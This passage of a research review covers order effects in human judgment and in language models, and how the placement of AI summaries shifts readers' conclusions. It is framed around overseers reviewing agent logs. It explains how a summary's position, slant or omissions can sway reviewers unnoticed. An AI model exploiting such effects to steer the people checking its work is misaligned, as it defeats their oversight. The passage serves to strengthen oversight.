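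Imhoff and Nickolaus think the data fit best if some students followed one proposal and others followed the other, a difference that the average hides. If so, an organisation could find no order effect across its reviewers as a group even though each reviewer was drawn strongly to one number.

Medical results are mixed as well. Bessis and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which family physicians gave different diagnoses depending on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination findings first. Wojciechowski and colleagues classify this as a recency effect. An emergency doctor who reads an AI summary of a chart is in a similar position, because the model sets the order of the test results and the history.

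In later medical research on how people evaluate a treatment, a 2002 experiment found a recency effect, but a 2018 retest found no order effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues report two explanations from the 2018 researchers. The retest used a different layout, and the original experiment had asked for an initial judgment, which may have served as an anchor. The retest did not repeat the diagnosis study, so it does not directly challenge the result for physicians.

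Auditors were an early test of the belief-adjustment model because they gather evidence about a company's accounts item by item and revise their opinion as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to them and, as its title indicates, found recency. Auditors work in a way that is close to step-by-step judgment, for which the model predicts the strongest recency. It would predict the same for someone who reviews an agent's actions one at a time.

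Experience may replace one bias with another. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments, varying the order of the information and the client's preferred answer. The order affected experienced professionals, but the client's preference did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. Perhaps order affected the experienced group more because they paid closer attention to the evidence. An organisation that chooses senior reviewers because they resist pressure cannot assume that they also resist order effects.

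Knowing how reliable each piece of evidence is does not seem to prevent order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned from repeated examples how well an aircraft's route and its identification signal predicted whether it was hostile or commercial. The order of the two clues still affected their beliefs, largely as Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts.

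### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers put different things first. In a 1985 mock trial that Engel and colleagues cite, the defence did better when it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. Jurors can use an opening statement to interpret the evidence that follows, much as Asch's participants used the first words to interpret the later ones. Experiments that find recency typically set one body of fairly clear evidence against another, such as a confident witness against an alibi. Clear evidence leaves less room for reinterpretation, and the contrast between the two sides favours the later one.

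A single summary can contain both interpretation and evidence. For example, it might open with "The agent completed its task with minor irregularities" and then list six findings. The opening line may shape how a reviewer reads the vague findings, while the last finding may have extra influence if it is clear and contradicts the rest. These two effects can cancel out, so finding no difference between two orderings of such a summary would not prove that order was harmless.

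Order effects also depend partly on how people give their judgment. Besides Qiao and Lagnado's study, evidence for this comes from a 1998 experiment described by Engel and colleagues. People who rated guilt after every item always showed recency, while those who rated it once showed recency only if they had also received background information. Experiments have fairly consistently found recency when people judge step by step, but have variously found primacy, recency and no order effect when people judge once at the end.

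Memory plausibly explains some of these results, but not all. In a 2005 mock-jury experiment, incriminating evidence had more influence when it came late in the trial, and Wojciechowski and colleagues report that jurors remembering it better may have contributed. But Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, found a recency effect even when participants could see all the earlier evidence. Participants watched eight coloured beads come out of a hidden box, one at a time, and estimated after each whether the box held mostly blue or mostly green beads. A row at the top of the screen showed every bead so far.

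Ashinoff and colleagues attribute the recency effect to people giving too little weight to their previous belief each time they update it. In one of their illustrations, a person keeps 88% of the earlier belief at each step (measured in log-odds, a scale on which Bayes' rule becomes addition). By the eighth bead, the first has only about 41% of the influence it should have. The beads did not form a story or need interpretation, so recency evidently occurs even with simple evidence. However, participants gave an estimate after every bead, so this is another result about step-by-step judgment.

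The effect of order also varies from person to person. In a 1990 experiment that Engel and colleagues summarise, mock jurors saw an ambiguous piece of evidence, with one side's explanation either before or after it. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were influenced more by the explanation when it came before the evidence, while those who scored low on the trait were influenced more when it came after. Order could therefore have opposite effects in two experiments with different kinds of participants, or on two teams of reviewers.

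The time between reading and deciding may matter too. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, studied 80 children aged six and nine. When the children updated their judgment after every item, the latest item had a strong but short-lived effect, while they also developed a stable belief that reflected all the evidence. If adults are similar, a reviewer who enters a rating right after reading the last finding would give it more weight than they would later. This temporary effect would influence a reviewer who stops an agent immediately, but might have faded by the time an auditor signs a report a week later.

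The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns long records. Engel and colleagues, Qiao and Lagnado, and Ashinoff and colleagues all used a dozen items or fewer, and Wojciechowski and colleagues used two blocks of text. These results apply best to someone reading a short summary. For an overseer who works through hundreds of log entries, the belief-adjustment model predicts a tendency towards primacy, but the recency found in short series is not evidence for or against that prediction.

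## Why models and people favour some positions, and how the patterns compare

Models and people can both favour the two ends of a sequence, and plots of their accuracy by position can look much the same. Research gives little reason to think the causes are the same, however, so a remedy that works on a model may not work on the person who reads its summary.

### How early text gains influence

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. A restriction called the causal mask limits this information to earlier tokens and the token itself, because the model is trained to predict each next token without access to it.

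Suppose an input has four tokens and each token attends equally to itself and every token before it, as roughly happens before training. After one layer, a quarter of the fourth token's content comes from each of the four tokens. The second layer mixes the four equally again, but the second, third and fourth tokens now all contain some of the first. The first token's content therefore reaches the fourth both directly and through the tokens in between. After two layers, 52% of the fourth token's content comes from the first token and only 6% from the fourth token itself.

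Residual connections pull the other way. They carry a token's existing content past each layer, so that attention adds to it instead of replacing it. If each layer takes half of a token's content from attention and half from the residual connection, the shares form a U:

| Where the fourth token's content comes from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
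| Half attention, half residual connection | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) extends this calculation to networks of any length and depth. To check it, Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 tokens affected the last one in an untrained 24-layer network with random weights. The curve had the predicted U-shape, and it hardly changed when the signals that encode each token's position were removed. After training, the network's curve was still U-shaped, with extra spikes at the boundaries between documents.

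Chowdhury cautions that this kind of influence differs from retrieval accuracy. The theory also limits the advantage at the end to the last token, so residual connections alone cannot explain why a model would favour a final document hundreds of tokens long.

Many transformers also weaken attention between distant tokens, which favours recent material more broadly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how this competes with the causal mask. If attention fades at a constant rate *m* per token, the token with the most influence on the last one stands at about this distance from it:

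distance = number of layers ÷ (*e*ᵐ − 1)

With *m* = 0.1, the distance is about 228 tokens in a 24-layer network and 456 in a 48-layer one. More layers therefore shift the balance towards early material, and faster fading shifts it towards recent material. This calculation leaves out residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine all three influences in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and find broad profiles that are often U-shaped.

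Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from this architecture. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) argues that a transformer has no built-in sense of order apart from its position signals, so primacy must come from the training data or the task. Chowdhury's untrained networks are strong evidence against that, but training clearly matters too. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, a U-shape appeared only if the match in the training data was always first or last. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favoured the beginning, deeper ones more strongly.

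### What training rewards

In news articles, emails and social media posts, something mentioned recently is more likely to come up again than something mentioned long ago. A model that learns to predict such text therefore has a reason to favour recent material. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether demands like this could produce the U-shaped curve. (Their paper shares its short title with the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues.)

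Researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. In one task, free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In another, running span, it had to give only the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random. Every running-span trial therefore required the final word, but only one in seven required the seventh from the end.

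Models trained on free recall recalled almost everything but tended to start at the beginning of the list. Models trained on running span favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed U-shaped recall. The Llama model still recalled nearly every word, though it now started from either end. A fill-in-the-blanks task, which is closer to ordinary training, gave a similar pattern, again with a much weaker U-shape for Llama.

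Free recall treats all positions alike, so it is less obvious why it produces primacy. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that reading from left to right was responsible, and trained two other kinds of model on the task. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a compressed state, showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder whose encoder lets each word draw on the words before and after it, was about equally likely to start recalling from any position. This supports the left-to-right explanation, although the two models differ in many other ways. Changing only the attention mask within one model would be a cleaner test.

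Transformers also tend to give the first token a lot of attention even when it carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, free recall got worse, especially at the start of the list, and the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape on the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms inside the same model.

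The experiments show that these two demands are enough to create a U-shape, but not whether ordinary training text makes the same demands in similar proportions.

### A model without attention

Mamba is a language model without attention. It keeps a fixed-size state that it updates with each token, so it cannot return to earlier tokens. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave it lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was again highest for statements near the beginning and the end.

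The recency effect arises because the state fades. If one of its channels keeps 90% of its content at each step, an item from 20 steps ago has 12% of its original strength. The primacy effect depends on a small set of channels that fade very slowly. Blocking the first statement from entering those channels sharply reduced the model's recall of it, while blocking it from the same number of random channels had little effect.

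Irrelevant text between the list and the question lowered recall, particularly of the last statements. Similarly, a distracting task just before a free-recall test removes much of the recency effect in people. Using the same verb in every statement deepened the dip in recall for the middle of the list. A log of near-identical commands might therefore be harder for such a model than a varied one of the same length.

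The type of architecture doesn't determine which end a model favours. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models, using random tokens so that meaning could not affect the result. Mistral favoured late positions and Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones. Gemma 2 moved from favouring the middle to favouring the end as the researchers repeated a token more often.

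### Models in psychologists' experiments

In a short memory test, Cao and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and two small open models lists of 12 words, and all three recognised the words perfectly at every position. The models did not show the human advantage for the first and last words, but no such advantage could appear when every score was perfect.

Judgment is a better comparison. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) adapted Asch's experiment on first impressions for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two job candidates in each of 200 pairs had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but the good traits were listed first for one candidate and last for the other. When asked to choose whom to interview, GPT-4o picked the candidate with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini's choices were evenly split. Claude refused to choose every time,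 sometimes pointing out that the candidates were identical.

Hämäläinen then asked for a separate rating of each candidate, from 1 to 5. This is closer to Asch's experiment, in which each group heard only one list.

| Model | Higher rating with good traits first | Higher rating with good traits last | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
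| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

All three models leaned towards recency, whereas Asch found primacy. GPT-4o had favoured the candidate whose good traits came first when it saw both candidates together, so the direction of its bias changed with the question. These models are old, and Hämäläinen asked for an immediate answer, so current models that reason before answering may behave differently.

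*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that jurors played by language models in simulated jury trials formed "sticky early impressions", and likens this to findings in legal psychology. However, experiments on people weighing legal evidence have more often found recency, where later evidence has more influence. Whether a model seems human-like can therefore depend on which human experiment a researcher compares it with.

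### Order against wording

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, measured how position competes with wording in Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. The model read two short, conflicting documents, such as an official guideline that recommended Agile and a team update that recommended Waterfall, and had to choose between the two words. Swapping the documents is not enough to isolate each influence, because the model may simply prefer one of the words. Fitch therefore used four versions of each item. Invented scores show how this works, with positive numbers favouring Waterfall:

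| First document | Second document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.2 |
| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.8 |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.2 |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.8 |

Waterfall averages 0.5 overall, which is the model's bias toward the word itself. It averages 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, and the primacy effect is half that difference, 0.3. It averages 1.5 as the update and −0.5 as the guideline, and the effect of the source is also half the difference, 1.0.

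Across 13 word pairs, Gemma 4 showed primacy in all ten prompt formats that Fitch tried, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. An otherwise undecided model would choose the first document's answer 54% of the time at the low end and 71% at the high end. Fitch concludes that the advantage of being placed first has no fixed value because it depends on the prompt.

The wording that identified the source had about four times the effect of position (1.05 versus 0.27) in the format that compared them most cleanly. That ratio would change with other labels, since a vaguer description of the source would presumably have less effect. The study also covered only one small model and very short documents, and even the direction of the position effect may not hold elsewhere. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found a recency effect,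 with models relying more on whichever source came immediately before the question.

### How models and people compare

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a fact | Often better at the ends, though current models show small gaps on easy tests | Better at the ends, usually with recency stronger in immediate recall |
| Selecting material for a summary | No consistent direction across models and materials | Often favour the opening of news articles, and draw more evenly on many longer texts |
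| Forming a belief | Primacy, recency or almost no effect | Often recency with clear, conflicting evidence, and primacy with ambiguous traits |
| Longer material | Sometimes a larger position gap, and more confusion between similar items | Poorer recall overall, and a predicted pull towards primacy in judgment |
| Reasoning first | Tends to reduce primacy | No reliable protection |
| Judging after each item | The final belief can depend on order | Fairly consistent recency |
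| Seeing the material again | Often improves accuracy | Recency can remain |

*The Interference Gap* (2026) compares human recall with that of DPR, a system that finds relevant passages. People recalled 78% of items in the first position, 52% in the tenth and 85% in the twentieth. DPR's figures were 89%, 61% and 68%. Both curves dip in the middle, but people did best at the end and DPR at the beginning. The paper attributes DPR's primacy effect to transformers paying extra attention to early tokens. A causal mask is unlikely to be the reason, because the standard version of DPR reads text in both directions, so similar curves may have different causes even among models.

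*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested order effects on recent models' beliefs by moving one strong piece of evidence among nine neutral ones and asking for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. For a hypothesis at around 50%, putting the strong evidence first instead of later made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and lowered Claude Opus 5's estimate by about 1.6 percentage points. These effects are not directly comparable with the much larger gaps of 15 to 19 points in mock-jury experiments. The belief-adjustment model predicts that people would show no order effect in this test, because neutral items leave a belief unchanged. A fair comparison would give models and people the same conflicting evidence.

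Reasoning before answering reduced the weight of the first position in both pairs of models compared. In Qwen3, it cut a primacy effect of about 4 points to about 1. In a version of Qwen3 trained on this kind of task, it overshot, turning a primacy effect of 1 point into a recency effect of nearly 2. Telling human reviewers to think harder might not have the same effect, since order influenced even the mock jurors who enjoyed hard thinking.

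A long session can harm a model's memory without producing a serial position effect. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study pairs of invented objects and locations, then answer 1,960 questions about them in one session. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 67% as the session went on. It still recognised nearly all the true pairs, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 13% to 65%. An overseer who asks a model many questions about a log might get more accurate answers by starting a new session from time to time.

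Models that update step by step can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence when it arrives in a different order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared how a language model and a standard statistical method handled the same observations in different orders. The statistical method always reached the same final state, but the language model's final estimates could differ. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), the order in which a simulated paediatrician consulted specialists changed its confidence in a diagnosis.

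Experiments on models can separate the effect of seeing evidence gradually from the effect of having already answered. *BayesBench* (2026) does this with two set-ups. In one, the model gets a fresh prompt with all the evidence so far each time it has to answer. In the other, the evidence arrives in a running conversation where the model can still see its earlier answers. The two effects are hard to separate in people, because a reviewer who has entered a provisional score can't start again as if they hadn't.

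Rereading also works differently for models than for people. If a prompt contains two copies of the same text, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first, which gets around the causal mask. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none, though it made little difference when the models reasoned first. The mask can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 67% on logic questions when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 47% when it came after them, no better than with no passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised the average accuracy of several Llama models by 6 to 10 points.

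Better accuracy doesn't prove that a model has become equally good at every position. Repetition addresses a known obstacle in the model that people don't face, because a reader can turn back and reinterpret an early statement in light of a later one. The Polish judges and the participants in the bead experiment could look back and still showed recency. Neither experiment required them to do so, and a structured second reading might help more than just being able to look back.

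### How far the curves share a cause

Similar demands may have shaped the serial position curves of models and people. Salvatore and colleagues draw on a theory that human memory favours recent items because people are more likely to need them again, and on an analysis in which starting from the beginning is the best way to recall a whole list. A model trained to predict human writing could come to favour the same positions for the same reasons. This plausibly explains the resemblance, but it concerns the purpose of memory rather than the mechanisms that most remedies act on.

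The mechanisms have much less in common. People remember early words partly because they rehearse them. In a transformer, early tokens gain influence by passing through many layers, while Mamba retains them through channels that fade slowly. Recency in human recall depends on words that are still fresh in memory. A transformer has the whole input available when it answers, so its recency must come from other sources, such as residual connections, weaker attention to distant tokens and training. Recency in human judgment may instead involve the contrast between a new item and the belief it contradicts.

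The U-shaped curve fits many retrieval tests, but studies of belief usually find an advantage at one end. An overseer cannot infer from a model's U-shaped accuracy curve which end of a summary will influence a reviewer more.

Remedies therefore need separate tests on models and on people. Qiao and Lagnado found no reliable order effect when people judged each side's evidence as a whole, which suggests asking reviewers for fewer intermediate ratings. That would not have prevented the order effect in Hämäläinen's second experiment, where each model already gave a single rating after reading a complete description. When order made a difference, the models usually favoured the candidate whose good traits came last.

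## What AI summaries and their placement do to readers' judgments

The mock-jury experiments changed the order of individual pieces of evidence. The placement of a whole AI summary, meaning where and when it appears relative to the material it summarises, can also vary. An overseer may read it before the record, after it or instead of it. Two large experiments varied placement, one with shoppers and one with people looking at search results. A smaller experiment compared AI summaries with the reviews they replaced, and several studies of doctors give some idea of how trained readers use such summaries.

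### A summary before or after the reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first saw the title, picture and description from Amazon, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four real reviews, and finally read the other. After each of these three stages, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. Each participant read the summary and the reviews in the same order for all four products.

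The researchers reversed the judgments in Amazon's own AI summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative summary. For example, the camera's autofocus was described as fast in one summary and slow in the other. The reviews were either all favourable (four or five stars) or all unfavourable (one or two stars). For each participant, the summary and the reviews agreed on two products and conflicted on the other two.

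To compare positive and negative material on one scale, Wang and colleagues used a measure they call directional influence:

directional influence = (rating after the source − rating before it) × direction of the source

The direction is +1 for positive material and −1 for negative material. If a negative summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, its directional influence is (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2. A score below zero means that the person's rating moved in the opposite direction from the source material.

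On average, the summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction. In the researchers' statistical model, it moved attitudes 0.503 points more when it came before the reviews than when it came after them. For the intention to buy, the difference was 0.442 points.

The model's coefficients can be combined to show the summary's influence on attitude in each situation, for someone whose previous rating was average:

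| | Positive summary | Negative summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| Summary after reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Nearly all of the placement effect comes from negative summaries. One likely reason is that a seller's description already makes a product look good, so a positive summary has little room to raise the rating. If so, the pattern depends on what readers already expect. An overseer who expects an agent to behave well would react most to a negative summary, while one who already suspects the agent might react most to a positive one.

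The reviews, by contrast, moved ratings by about the same amount whether they came first or second. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first source they see, meaning that their later judgments stay close to it, and that only the reviews could displace an existing anchor.

Readers also sided with the reviews when the two sources conflicted. After participants read the reviews, 43% of their attitude ratings stayed the same when the reviews agreed with the summary's direction, and 23% did when the reviews conflicted with it. Conflict made less difference for the summary, with 55% of ratings staying the same when the sources agreed and 46% when they conflicted.

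Some participants said they trusted people more than AI, but the reviews may also have outweighed the summary because they were more vivid. One negative camera review came from a photographer whose shutter jammed during a shoot and who had to refund the client. The summary said only that customers were disappointed with the camera's reliability. An agent's log has the authority of a primary source, but most of its entries are far less vivid than that review, so it might not outweigh a summary as easily.

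### How much of the effect lasted

These figures measure how far ratings moved immediately after the summary, not where they ended up. A summary that comes first could have a large effect that the reviews then undo. Wang and colleagues' anchoring test does not show whether this happened, because it pools the separate rating changes after each source instead of comparing people's final ratings.

Their published estimates do allow a rough calculation. Averaged over both orders, the reviews moved attitudes 0.67 points further when they conflicted with the summary than when they agreed with it. People who read the reviews first had not yet seen the summary, so a conflict could not have affected their response to the reviews. The whole difference must therefore come from the people who read the summary first, for whom it would be about twice as large, or 1.34 points.

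In that group, half of the reviews pushed ratings further in the summary's direction and half pushed them back, 1.34 points harder. On average, this removes half of 1.34 points from the summary's influence:

| Summary's influence on attitude | Summary first | Reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the summary | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Removed by the reviews that followed | 0.67 | 0 |
| Left in the final rating | 0.22 | 0.39 |

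The calculation combines two models that adjust for slightly different things, so it is too imprecise to show that a summary has more lasting influence when it comes last. But there is no sign that the summary influenced the final rating more when it came first. These participants gave a rating after every stage, so the result fits earlier studies of step-by-step judgment, which usually find recency effects.

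Placing the summary first therefore seems most dangerous when people read nothing else, since they would keep the full effect of 0.89 points. Wang and colleagues raise this concern, citing Pew Research Center research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on a link. Everyone in the experiment went on to the reviews, but there were only four, whereas an overseer might have 580 turns to read.

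### What readers noticed about their own judgment

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the reviews most helpful on average, at 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. In about 28% of cases, however, they ranked the reviews above the summary although the summary had changed their rating more, while the reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call the first pattern unrecognised reliance and suggest that warning people not to trust AI may not help, since these participants were already sceptical.

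The evidence for unrecognised reliance is weaker than for the placement effect. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they asked which source was helpful, not which one changed the person's mind. Someone might change their rating sharply after the summary, change it back after the reviews, and reasonably call the reviews more helpful. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to rely on overseers' own reports of whether a summary influenced them.

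Readers did notice when the sources openly conflicted. When the sources agreed, 89% said they had all the information they needed, compared with 81% when the sources conflicted. An overseer who finds that a summary contradicts the record may likewise want to look further, but an omission gives no such signal.

### A summary at the top or in the middle of a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested placement on a single page. They gave 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. For about four fifths of the participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.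 The rest saw no summary.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and snippets on the page. The summaries therefore added no facts that the control group lacked, so the experiment is a good test of what happens when a summary selects one side of a balanced record.

Readers' attitudes moved towards the side the summary presented. On a six-point scale, a summary of benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and a summary of harms lowered them by 0.40. The summaries, mainly those of harms, also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

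Where the summary was placed affected attitudes less than whether there was a summary at all. The effect of placement was statistically significant, but it accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes left after the model had allowed for other factors (partial eta squared = .004), compared with 5.2% for having a summary.

| Top compared with middle | Change in attitude | p-value |
|---|---|---|
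| Summary of benefits | +0.15 | .161 |
| Summary of harms | −0.26 | .033 |

Only the placement effect for harms was significant by itself, but the two effects did not differ reliably, so this is not good evidence that placement matters only for summaries of harms. Both effects are small compared with the full scale, but not compared with the effect of the summaries themselves. Splitting the average effect by placement gives a drop in attitudes of roughly 0.5 points for a summary of harms at the top of the page and 0.3 points for one in the middle.

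Xu and colleagues found no significant effect of placement on intentions or policy support, but their experiment could have missed a small one. They planned it to detect effects of at least 0.2 standard deviations, and the effects of placement on attitudes were only 0.10 and 0.17. The estimates for intentions (0.12 points for benefits and 0.17 for harms) were in the same direction as those for attitudes but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates for policy support were close to zero or inconsistent.

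The researchers interpret the effect on attitudes as anchoring, but attention could also explain it. Some people probably skim a page from the top and lose interest before the middle. The researchers found that people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, but this doesn't show that they read a summary in the middle as carefully as one at the top. The distinction matters for designing review tools because, if the cause is attention, moving the summary down the page mostly means that fewer people read it.

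Placement had no detectable effect on how useful or trustworthy people found the summary. A company that compares two layouts of a review tool by asking staff which summary they trust more could therefore miss a difference in the staff's judgments.

Separating immediate effects from lasting ones makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. Xu and colleagues asked for a judgment once, after people had seen the whole page, and found a small effect of placement. The much larger effect in Wang's experiment was people's immediate reaction to the summary, and when the reviews came after the summary, they seem to have reversed most of that reaction. The experiments also differed in how far apart they placed the material, since a summary in the middle of a page still comes before half the results.

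### Summaries that change the tone of their source

The inheritance view depends on readers adopting a summary's slant. Alessa and her co-authors at UC San Diego only assumed this in their preprint, but they added an experiment with people for the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025).

According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper and the university both describe this as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

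The researchers picked the summaries because they had changed the tone of the review so much. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that all of them had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore tests framing, which is how the wording presents the same subject, and shows that a large error in framing can change decisions. It does not test position, because the researchers did not choose summaries for leaning on the opening of a review or vary the order of anything that participants read. (The paper's average primacy score rose to 10.12% with the addition of two newer models, but the purchase experiment did not use that score.)

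On average, AI summaries of product reviews may make people only slightly more likely to buy, though news reports could easily give the impression of a large effect. When Alessa and colleagues tested four older models in their preprint, only about 4% of summaries made a neutral or negative review positive. More summaries made a positive review neutral (6–7% for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini). If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, purchases would rise by only 1.3 points overall, and the summaries that toned down praise might cancel even that. A small average effect shouldn't reassure an overseer much, though, because a summary that makes one serious incident look routine can do harm even if the other 24 that day are accurate.

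The size of the effect is also less certain than it looks from the published statistics. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78, which implies about 660 purchase decisions if the two conditions had similar numbers, or nine or ten per person. The test treats every decision as independent, although one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A separate analysis, which does account for repeated responses from the same person, found that people would pay 4.5% more after reading the summary, a much smaller effect than the one on purchases.

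The experiment also had no group that read faithful summaries, so it cannot show how much of the 32-point gap came from the change of tone. Any summary is shorter and tidier than a customer's own review, and that alone might make a product more appealing. The change of tone is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. One of the paper's reviewers asked how large an alteration has to be before it matters, and the researchers agreed that this remains unknown. A summary with one sentence too many about the opening of a log alters its source much less than a summary that turns criticism into praise.

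### Doctors with the record open

Unlike shoppers, overseers are trained, are accountable for their decisions and can open the record. The closest evidence on how such readers use AI summaries comes from medicine, though none of the following studies varied when the doctor saw the summary.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They had the health record for every patient and, for some patients, also an AI summary with references to the original notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, even though the record was available throughout.

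This did not measurably harm their answers. Accuracy was 86.7% with a summary available and 88.1% without one, a difference well within the range of chance. The physicians also seem to have had some sense of when the summary was not enough. They used only the summary for 83% of the questions about heart procedures, but for 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug.

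Verma and colleagues' task was easier than much oversight work because the physicians knew from each question what to look for. A physician asked about a patient's valve disease could see if the summary had left it out. A reviewer asked only whether an agent did anything wrong has no such cue to look for, for example, a change to log permissions at turn 290.

Clinicians seem to find more omissions when something points to them. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software listed ten possible omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians independently judged each possible omission. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries (96%). In another study, described by TechTarget, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI discharge summaries, apparently without such a list. They flagged omissions in 25% of the summaries and rated 88%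 as having no potential for harm. The two studies used different summaries and standards, so the gap between 96% and 25% doesn't measure how much physicians miss. There also isn't always a correct answer, since at least one clinician in *OmitEHR* accepted 141 of the 250 suggested omissions but both accepted only 71.

### An AI report before the consultation

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized clinical trial of 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of them first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a report that included suggested diagnoses and tests. The 111 specialists read the report just before they saw the patient. For the remaining patients, the report gave only age and sex.

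The researchers could not tell the specialists' notes on patients with a full AI report from their notes on the other patients better than chance, and found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If the report had strongly anchored the specialists, the notes might have differed. Tao and colleagues regard the results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the AI had written.

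This finding is good evidence against a large, uniform shift in how the specialists practised, but weaker evidence against anchoring. If the report moved one specialist towards a diagnosis of asthma and another away from it, it would have changed both decisions but left the overall mix of diagnoses the same. The report and the specialist's notes agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases and disagreed in few. In most of the others, the specialist had written nothing to compare. The agreement doesn't show that the report influenced the specialists either, since a correct report and a competent doctor should usually agree.

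After spending about 15 seconds on the report, the specialists also examined the patient themselves. This gave them independent evidence, which the shoppers got from the reviews but many overseers don't gather. Their consultations were still 29% shorter than those without a full report, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. They may have saved time by skipping questions the chatbot had already asked, but they also had less opportunity to discover what it had missed.

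Evidence from another hospital suggests that professional readers sometimes miss errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that resident doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries, while the senior physicians who checked the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted polished text too much, which is the hospital's concern, or the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. In either case, the senior physicians found errors the residents had missed.

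### From shoppers to overseers

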